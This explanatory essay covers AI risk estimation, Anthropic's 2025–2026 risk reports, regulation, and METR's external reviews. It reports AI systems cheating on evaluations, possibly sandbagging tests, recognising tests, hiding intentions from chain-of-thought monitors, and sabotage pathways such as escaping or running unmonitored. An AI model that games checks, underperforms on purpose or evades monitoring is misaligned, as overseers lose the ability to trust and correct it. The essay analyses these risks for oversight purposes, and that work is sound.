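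Suppose the extortion analysts are overconfident and publish much narrower ranges: 29 to 31 groups, 11.5 to 12.5 attempts, a probability of success of 0.087 to 0.093, and damage of $1.15m to $1.25m. Every combination of these values gives an expected loss between $33.4m and $45.0m, so the system always meets the $50m limit. But if criminals have the second method of taking control, all of those results are too low by a third, and the system fails throughout the corrected range of $50.1m to $67.6m.

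A range can also miss the true value even when the model's structure is correct. Safety analysts for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, in the US, assumed that water would take a long time to seep from the surface to the waste. Later evidence could have raised one of the values behind this assumption about 10,000-fold. Testing the model with values twice or ten times as high would have given little warning of such a large change.

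Agreement among experts doesn't solve the problem if they share a blind spot, as SaferAI's simulated experts might. A more demanding test would use people with different information, or a model built by a team that hadn't seen the original.

A result that changes greatly with its assumptions may accurately reflect how little anyone knows. If reviewers reward stability for its own sake, analysts have a reason to narrow their ranges and leave out awkward scenarios. A developer who publishes an estimate of $6.4m to $486m, with good evidence for each assumption's range, gives the regulator more information than one who publishes $33.4m to $45.0m with no evidence.

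### Sensitivity auditing

Analysts can vary only the assumptions they have noticed. They may also have inherited some from whoever commissioned the work, such as which harms count and who has the burden of proof. In *What do I make of your latinorum?*, Saltelli and several co-authors proposed sensitivity auditing to examine these choices in models that inform policy. The title comes from Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a priest uses Latin to put off a young man who wants to get married, and they worried that mathematics can be used the same way.

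They argue that when the uncertainties and stakes are high, technical analysis and ordinary peer review are not enough, so more people should take part and analysts should state their value judgements. Under their seven rules, auditors should watch for mathematics that serves mainly to impress, look for unstated assumptions, and check the quality of the inputs, including whether anyone has overstated or understated the uncertainties. Modellers should find their sensitive assumptions before critics do, be transparent, make sure they are answering the right question, and explore all the assumptions together.

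An auditor of the extortion estimate might start with the cleanup costs it omits. If each of the roughly 184 companies that criminals break into without being paid spends $100,000 on cleanup, the total loss rises from $38.9m to $57.2m and the system fails. No analysis of the original four parameters could have revealed this, because cleanup cost was not one of them.

The auditor would also ask who benefits from each definition. A developer might exclude cleanup as an ordinary cost of running a network, while an insurer that pays the bills would want to include it, and both could be honest. The auditor could publish the result under both definitions, so that the regulator has to choose one openly.

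Sensitivity auditing can go on indefinitely, since a determined critic can always find another assumption, and auditors have interests too. The break-even question helps because a critic who objects to an assumption can recalculate the loss and say whether the decision changes, as it does with cleanup costs. But changing a parameter's value can't settle some objections, such as the objection that dollars are the wrong measure of a harm. If a ransomware attack closes a hospital, the model includes the money the hospital loses, but the patients might care far more about the treatment they missed.

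## What developers publish and what the law asks for

AI developers know more about their systems than outside analysts such as SaferAI do, but they publish far fewer calculations and argue mostly in prose. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed of these arguments and has issued enough risk reports for readers to follow how its reasoning changes.

### Anthropic's reports from October 2025 to August 2026

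Anthropic's safety policy said that, once its systems passed a certain capability threshold, the company would have to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did an early practice run with Claude Opus 4 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They were moderately confident that the system had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. They didn't consider this sufficient, so they also examined the most plausible routes to sabotage one by one.

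They called the result a risk report because the term "safety case" might imply that the system met a level of risk fixed in advance, and they were not arguing that. A critic who finds a serious flaw in a safety case can say that the system hasn't passed, but if the same flaw is in a risk report, the critic can say only that the risk grade should be higher, and the company need not act on that.

The pilot's conclusion applied to a limited set of systems and described the risks as of summer 2025. By October, the company was selling newer systems. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) stated the conditions under which the argument would also cover a later system. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so readers knew that the grade didn't apply to those two.

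| Date | Main systems covered | Grade for misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier systems |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system, Model 2 | Low |

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and planned to publish a risk report every three to six months, starting with that month's *Risk Report*. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, from the same month, made three main claims. The first was that experience with earlier systems gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. The second was that an alignment assessment, which looks for signs of misalignment before release, had found no such goals. The third was that the system wasn't capable enough to undermine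 the assessment. The second claim depends on the third, because a good result means little if the system could have faked it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Mythos Preview, said that the risk had risen but kept the grade at "very low". Three days later, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. It recorded the change in a dated changelog, so readers could see that the evidence was narrower than they might have thought.

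### The argument in the August report

The August *Risk Report* is 186 pages long and includes events up to 15 July. It covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section describes eight pathways to catastrophe. An AI system could put less than full effort into safety research or sabotage it, plant hidden weaknesses in code or training data to help later systems, escape from the company's computers or run on them unmonitored, or interfere with decisions at other AI developers and in governments.

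Anthropic adds together the risk from these eight pathways, the risk from any others, and the risk from misalignment that someone causes deliberately. It divides the risk from the eight pathways into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (appearing across a broad range of inputs), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind,

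risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not graded | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Graded together with harm | Low | Likely |

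This has the structure of a risk model, but most of its values are words instead of numbers. Suppose one reader takes "very low" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards prevent 80% of the harm, while another takes them to mean 10% and 55%. Both readings are consistent with the wording, but the second reader's estimate of the risk from pervasive misalignment is 22.5 times the first's.

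Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier systems, experiments in which it trained systems to misbehave, the specific training these systems received, and the alignment assessment. It says each reason makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the combined conclusion is stronger than what any single reason supports.

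That is reasonable if the reasons are independent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each piece of evidence is three times as probable if there is no such misalignment as if there is. Four independent pieces lower the probability of misalignment to 1.2%, but four that repeat the same observation lower it only to 25%.

The four reasons all assume Anthropic's first claim, that its systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight. In tests, the systems were bad at hiding their actions, choosing when to misbehave, and reasoning without writing down the steps. But a system with strong covert capabilities might do badly on these tests on purpose. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

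Anthropic also lists ways its conclusion could be wrong. Systems may have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and capabilities may change suddenly as systems grow. This last possibility limits how far the conclusion applies to future systems, even if it is right about present ones.

The argument about safeguards has a similar weakness. Anthropic reasons that a system would usually need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, that many of them would happen where the company is monitoring, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30 independent attempts. But if monitoring can't detect that kind of behaviour at all, it will miss every attempt, however many there are.

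### When the grade departs from the argument

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment grade from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents because it had become less certain. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the old grade.

There can be a good reason for a grade to be worse than its argument implies. Suppose an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the probability is 1 in 100. The overall probability is

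0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

This is about eleven times the figure in the argument, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If an incident raises the chance of error from 10% to 20%, the overall probability nearly doubles, even though the argument itself is unchanged. The incidents can therefore be evidence about how far to trust Anthropic's reasoning, even if none came close to a catastrophe.

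Outsiders could check this if the company treated its doubt as a parameter and said roughly how large it was, which claims the incidents had weakened, and what evidence would reduce the doubt. Without that information, a critic can't tell whether Anthropic added a small margin to an estimate near the boundary or a large margin to an estimate far below it. A company could also lower a grade in the same way, which would be much more worrying.

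The argument may never have supported "very low". Anthropic's eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. As thezvi notes, the total risk must then be at least "low", because a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts. Either "low" means different things in different places, or Anthropic's own claims already ruled out "very low".

Anthropic also had Claude review the draft and published the review. According to The Next Web, the review revealed that senior people had argued both for and against the change. Readers would learn more from those arguments than from the resulting grade.

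Anthropic also revised an older grade because its filters against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its systems. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the exchanges with another of its AI systems, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

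In February, Anthropic graded the risk from its systems as very low without considering these platforms. It now says that the risk at the time was low rather than very low. Readers can follow the correction because the August analysis includes a scenario that the February one left out. The company added that finding one gap made it more likely that there were others. That is a reason to raise a grade by more than the risk from the gap itself.

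### Thresholds that changed between reports

Anthropic changed two of its capability thresholds before the August report. The one for new biological and chemical weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" people who want to build them. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its systems may significantly help such people but don't meet the new threshold. Someone who read only that the systems were below the threshold could miss that they might have exceeded the old one. To prevent this, a developer could report the result under both wordings for at least one cycle.

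Another threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In August, Anthropic said that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), however, found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November that seemed to disagree. In the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the system did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. In a filing to investors dated one day later, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future systems. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about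 a single system and the second is about where the company's research is heading. A developer therefore has to say which of these a threshold applies to, or it could choose whichever answer suits it.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would within weeks publish its own analysis of its pace of AI development, including where it stood against its policy.

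### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. The company tests a system, decides which level it has reached, and considers whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Outsiders mostly see this work in system cards, which report test results and describe safeguards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, extends safety cases to training. A company can cause harm while still training a system, and documents published at release come too late to prevent that.

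Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines critical capability levels and sets lower "alert thresholds" for the company's tests, to give some warning before a system reaches a critical level. Under the September 2025 version, when a system reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the system. The case must show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The framework doesn't say what probability of harm would count as manageable.

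In its 2025 framework, Meta starts by naming catastrophic outcomes, then describes scenarios that could lead to them and asks whether its system would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. This is closer to a causal model than a list of test scores is. But the word "uniquely" makes the test narrow, because if three companies' systems each make the same attack ten times easier, none of them uniquely enables it.

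None of these three frameworks expresses acceptable risk as a probability or includes a sensitivity analysis. Anthropic's August report explains how the parts of its estimate combine but rates most of them only in words. It also discloses mistakes that weaken the company's case, and The Next Web found that no rival had published a comparable account of failures in its safeguards. The published calculations with probabilities, ranges and tests of the assumptions come from outside groups such as SaferAI, which don't have the developers' internal evidence.

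### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI systems in Europe to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The Code covers much of what an outsider would need to check an estimate. For dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, companies must develop scenarios and build risk models using at least state-of-the-art methods. They must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, though they may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

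Companies send the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these systems, in a Model Report. In it, they must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins they have allowed, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

That last duty comes close to requiring break-even values. In the extortion example with a $50m limit, the developer would have to say that its justification fails if average damage rises above $1.54m, or if criminals find a second way of taking control. Anthropic's August argument would no longer hold, to take one obvious condition, if its systems turned out to have strong covert capabilities. The AI Office could then watch for evidence of these conditions without rebuilding the whole argument.

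The public receives much less than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but companies can remove material that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't specifically require the summaries to include the conditions under which the justification would fail. The AI Office can therefore check a company's reasoning in much more detail than a journalist or a rival researcher can.

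### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue that build very large AI systems. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a system will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of several ways the law lists, such as help with biological weapons or an AI system evading its developer's control.

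When these companies release a new system, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their systems internally. The law doesn't require a probability, a list of assumptions or a sensitivity analysis. A company could probably comply by summarizing its conclusion and naming its tests, without giving enough detail for readers to reconstruct the argument.

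Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This lets readers know that part of the argument is missing, and investigators may later be able to see it.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This could be the law's most useful provision for checking risk estimates, because a court deciding whether a grade such as "very low" was reasonable would have to examine the evidence and reasoning the company had at the time.

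A company must comply with the framework it publishes under the law, but it can also maintain a more demanding one voluntarily. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which the campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for adopting a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He objected that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses its systems internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Most of the eight pathways in the August report begin inside the company, so if Calvin is right, the compliance framework sets no binding rules for many of the risks the report discusses.

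New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a system that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Enforcing that prohibition would have required someone to decide whether a company's reasoning was good enough. Later amendments dropped it and brought the law closer to California's, although New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

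Illinois' SB 315 uses audits, and the value of an audit depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve an estimate that left out the contractors' platforms, as long as the framework didn't mention them. Checking whether the argument supports its conclusion would mean judging the list of scenarios as well, which is much harder and leaves more room for disagreement.

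These state laws may not last in their present form. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with Congress, which Calvin has criticized, saying it would override significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. He also said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

### Should development wait for the justification?

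Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart proposed a much stricter rule in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They argue that when a developer relies on tests to show that its system is safe, regulators should require it to identify and justify the assumptions behind those tests. These assumptions are that the developer has considered all the important threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real dangers, and that the testers have drawn out the system's full abilities. They would halt development if the tests reveal unacceptable danger or the developer can't adequately justify the assumptions.

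None of the laws described here makes companies stop if an assumption is weak. The EU Code comes closest, since companies must justify their conclusions and should not proceed if they find the risks unacceptable. But the company makes that judgement first, under criteria it wrote. California requires companies to publish summaries and follow their own frameworks.

Anthropic's August report, which states its assumptions unusually clearly, shows how demanding the proposal would be. The company claims that its list of threats is sufficient and that its systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it admits that the second claim could be wrong. Under Barnett and Thiergart's rule, a regulator would have to decide whether this was adequate, and if it decided against the company, work would have to stop. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions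 well, so a strict regulator might halt all development of the most capable systems. People who think those systems could cause a catastrophe may think the rule should have this effect.

Their rule would not have caught every error. Anthropic's February analysis did not cover the contractors' platforms, and nobody outside the company could have known that from the text. A regulator might have found the list of scenarios adequate and allowed development to continue. The rule also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about doubts, because a regulator can easily reject an assumption that the developer openly calls uncertain.

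Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, argued in 2024 for accepting early risk assessments and commitments even if their justification is incomplete, because companies and regulators can improve them only by using them. If everyone waits for a rigorous method, companies will continue to build AI systems without any assessment. Other industries had decades to develop their safety standards, and AI developers may not have that long.

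Karnofsky later co-wrote Anthropic's pilot report, which is a small test of his argument. Bowman and colleagues say that writing it and responding to reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of the threats. The work also contributed to training changes meant to make the AI's reasoning easier to monitor. Less than a year later, Anthropic published a far more detailed argument and corrected one of its earlier grades. It might have done none of this if the first report had needed to meet Barnett and Thiergart's standard.

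But the company also changed its thresholds during that time, and its systems became much more capable. Learning by practice helps only if the assessments improve faster than the danger grows and society can survive the early mistakes. Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months on its contractors' platforms, apparently without serious harm, but the same mistake with a more capable system could have been catastrophic.

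## Review by an outsider with access to unpublished evidence

Readers of a published risk report have to trust the developer about whatever the report leaves out. An external reviewer who can see internal documents and question staff takes less on trust, and can tell the public whether the unpublished evidence supports the conclusion. Three examples, all by METR, are *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic's overall grade each time, but in the May review it found the report's own evidence too weak to establish that grade.

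### How METR grades a report

METR picks out the main claims in a report and assesses each in three ways. It judges adequacy of information by asking whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, or could easily clear up an ambiguity by sharing more. It judges analytical rigour by asking whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is appropriately confident in it. Finally, METR decides whether it agrees with the claim, this time also considering evidence from other sources. It can therefore agree with a claim that it rates poorly on rigour.

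METR grades each objection by its effect on the report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue makes METR disagree with it. None of the three reviews contains a critical issue.

A finding of no critical issues is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR won't call any issue critical, even in a very bad argument, if it has good outside reasons to believe the conclusion. In May, METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers weren't good enough.

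A reviewer with the full text can also judge what the developer removed from the public version. For the pilot, Anthropic asked METR to apply four tests:

- Scope: what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- Justification: are its stated reasons right?
- Balance: do the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: does any redacted passage bear on one of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

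In March, METR applied the same tests to five passages that Anthropic had removed from its sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR found that one was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had removed the fifth for public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention operational security. METR thought publishing any of the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one with little downside.

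These tests cover only what a developer writes down and then removes, so a developer could pass all four by keeping awkward material out of the first draft. METR didn't judge whether facts that Anthropic had told it privately belonged in the report. In May there were no specific redactions to assess, but the section relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have published them.

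### What access added in the pilot

The 2025 pilot shows what a reviewer can learn by asking questions. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning an AI system writes before it answers. If a developer penalises a system for writing down bad intentions, the system may stop writing them but still act on them.

Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the published text could have raised the same question, but Anthropic would have had no particular reason to check.

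METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR managed to interview only one employee, whose account broadly matched the company's answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than into earlier systems. These estimates were among the few redacted details that were material to METR's assessment, so the public had to trust METR's judgment of figures that METR had itself taken on trust from Anthropic.

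An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. Anthropic dealt with many of these before publication, and the published version lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, some of them new. The remaining disagreement was mostly about reasoning that never appears in writing. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue misaligned goals almost by instinct, but considered this unlikely. It also asked Anthropic to say more clearly which evidence its conclusions depended on.

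### Two objections in March

By March the report covered eight pathways to catastrophe instead of nine. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it had two major objections to the argument.

One was about evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals mainly with artificial scenarios, and METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of them as artificial. Without a study of how often this happened and whether it changed the system's behaviour, good results were weaker evidence. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, while measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two systems in the same way. None of this misbehaviour was severe, but an assessment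 that missed it may also have missed something worse.

This objection mattered more for three pathways: holding back effort on safety research, poisoning training data and distorting government decisions. Anthropic's case that these added little risk relied on the alignment assessment, so METR only "mostly" agreed with the conclusion. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic.

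The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. METR wanted predictions that a test could prove wrong, such as how complex a task an AI system would have to complete before it could carry out a given kind of sabotage. Anthropic revised its report in early March, and METR then dropped its request for such predictions, along with one other significant issue and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions, so readers can see which changes followed its criticism.

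Unpublished evidence didn't always help Anthropic's case. The company had automatically scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had checked the unscanned tasks by hand, and METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. In another exchange, Anthropic said that one of its experiments was flawed and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's skill at covert sabotage. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed flaws in the other experiments.

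### The survey of 16 employees

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its systems posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic worries that very fast research by AI could upset the balance of power within and between countries, or lead to catastrophe if the AI systems had dangerous goals. It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and so was not close to automating AI research. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk was very low in all of them.

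Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they no longer showed its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

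As METR pointed out, that answer covers everything from 0% to 50%. All 16 employees would have ticked the same box whether they put the chance at 1% or 40%. The survey could show that most staff didn't expect the replacement to happen, but "very low" is a much stronger claim.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Three thought the replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the system on reflection. In its risk report, the company wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

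This was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested saying instead that one participant had not directly answered, and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. In its post about the review, METR (2026) described the error as counting a missing response as a negative one. Outsiders could find the five higher answers in the document Anthropic had published with Opus 4.6, but they could not have known that one person's answer was missing.

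METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it warned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey.

Questioning only the people who gave high answers can distort a survey even if nobody pressures them to change their answers. Suppose four of 16 employees really think the replacement is likely. Two of them misread the question and tick "unlikely", while two colleagues who think it unlikely misread it and tick "likely". The mistakes cancel out, so the count is still four. If the company then questions only the four who ticked "likely", the two who misread the question correct themselves and the count falls to two. To avoid this, the company would have to question people who gave low answers as well.

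The wording may also have affected the answers. The survey's title and opening line told employees that their answers would help decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached ASL-4, a level with stricter safety requirements. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately, because its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of people's accounts of how AI affects their work.

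METR recommended more neutral wording, more participants, and either a lowest option such as "<1% chance" or letting participants enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe what access each participant had to the system and how long they had it. Someone who has used a system for two days may have little idea what it could do with better tools.

### A correct conclusion and a justified one

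Even a perfect survey would not have completed the argument. Anthropic had not explained why dangerous automation should appear in AI research before it appears in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought it probably would, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between AI systems and human experts in each field. It also objected that research could speed up enormously without full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress might become dangerously fast even with people still choosing the direction.

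METR's grades separate the claims from the reasoning that connects them:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

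METR accepted the report's starting point and its conclusion but wasn't sure that the conclusion followed. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low. Anthropic's private evidence, which included examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, helped but was not enough. METR was persuaded by its own tests of the system and by the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

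A few months without reports of a capability can be strong evidence that an AI system lacks it, although ten years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a rare risk. Suppose there was a 20% chance in February that Opus 4.6 could automate such a field. Many people were using the system, so if it could, somebody would probably have noticed and said so by May. If the chance of such a report was 90%, the absence of one lowers the 20% to 2.4%.

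Anthropic could not have used those months of silence to justify its grade in February, because they hadn't happened yet. METR later considered the company's conclusion correct, but Anthropic had not published enough evidence to show that the conclusion was reasonable at the time. If we judged Anthropic only by whether its grade was right, we would miss this problem.

The difference matters most for the next system. Suppose employees privately put the chance of replacing a researcher at 1%, 15% and 45% for three successive systems. The company could run the same survey each time and report that nobody thought the threshold was met. A sound argument would become harder to make as the danger grew, but the company could keep giving this reassurance until staff thought replacement more likely than not.

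A developer also cannot count on outside evidence to fill the gap. If it keeps a system for internal use, as Anthropic has done with Model 2, there is no public use to learn from. The developer's employees may notice what the system can do, but outsiders would have to rely on the developer to tell them.

### Who controls the review

METR and Anthropic had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked each review before METR published it. In the pilot, METR understood informally that the check was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes to the pilot review or the May review. In the March review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

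In March and May, Anthropic could also veto publication altogether. METR said this was because the review process was still a pilot. METR aims to limit the company's power to redacting sensitive information. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never been published, though they wouldn't have known what it contained.

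Anthropic let METR publish a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which counts in the company's favour. But all three reviews agreed with Anthropic's overall grade, so they don't show how the company would have handled a review that rejected it. A reviewer who knows about a veto may also soften criticism in advance, and readers couldn't detect this.

Money could compromise a reviewer too. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access to their systems and tokens, the units in which they measure and sell usage. Although METR could keep operating without a fee from Anthropic, it needs the company's cooperation to review unpublished evidence.

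Reviews also take time. METR started work on the February report on 6 March and published its findings on 8 May. By then Anthropic had released an assessment of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's review didn't cover. If a developer releases a new system every few months, each review can be one system behind by the time it is published.

In May, METR also left out of its review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, the part of the report that had overlooked the contractors' platforms. Even with access to unpublished evidence, it might not have discovered the problem. The Next Web reports that the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, and that nobody could find the flagged conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

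Anthropic has since given some control over reviews to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. An April 2026 policy change lets the trust request external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The trust had not requested a review when the August report came out, and the blogger thezvi thought it should at least do so next time.

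### The review written by Claude

Mythos 5, the version of Claude that reviewed the August report, was one of the systems the report assessed. Anthropic gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. Claude's access was in some ways broader than METR's, since it could search for evidence itself instead of waiting for staff to send it. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes.

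Claude began by stating its conflict of interest and called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful. But it said one part of the section was more reassuring than the full record justified. It also said that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Finally, it criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment, when the company could have published a less specific account.

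The balance test is meant to settle criticisms like that last one. METR could have read about the incident and told the public whether Anthropic had good reasons to withhold it. Instead, readers have Claude's opinion but can't see the incident. Anthropic accepted that the criticisms were fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway.

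The favourable part of Claude's review deserves little weight. Anthropic trained Claude, chose its instructions and decided whether to publish the review. A system with hidden goals would also have a reason to call the report faithful. The criticisms are more useful because people can check them against the company's records without trusting Claude. A quick search by an AI system could help a human reviewer decide what to ask for, but someone outside the company would still need to see the answers.

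### Assessing four companies at once

METR has also tried assessing risk without starting from a developer's own argument. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal systems, including unedited chains of thought, and to unpublished information about how they used AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which unpublished facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four.

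The public report did not need the companies' approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. The assessment covered the systems the companies were using internally at the time, so they couldn't avoid scrutiny by not releasing a system.

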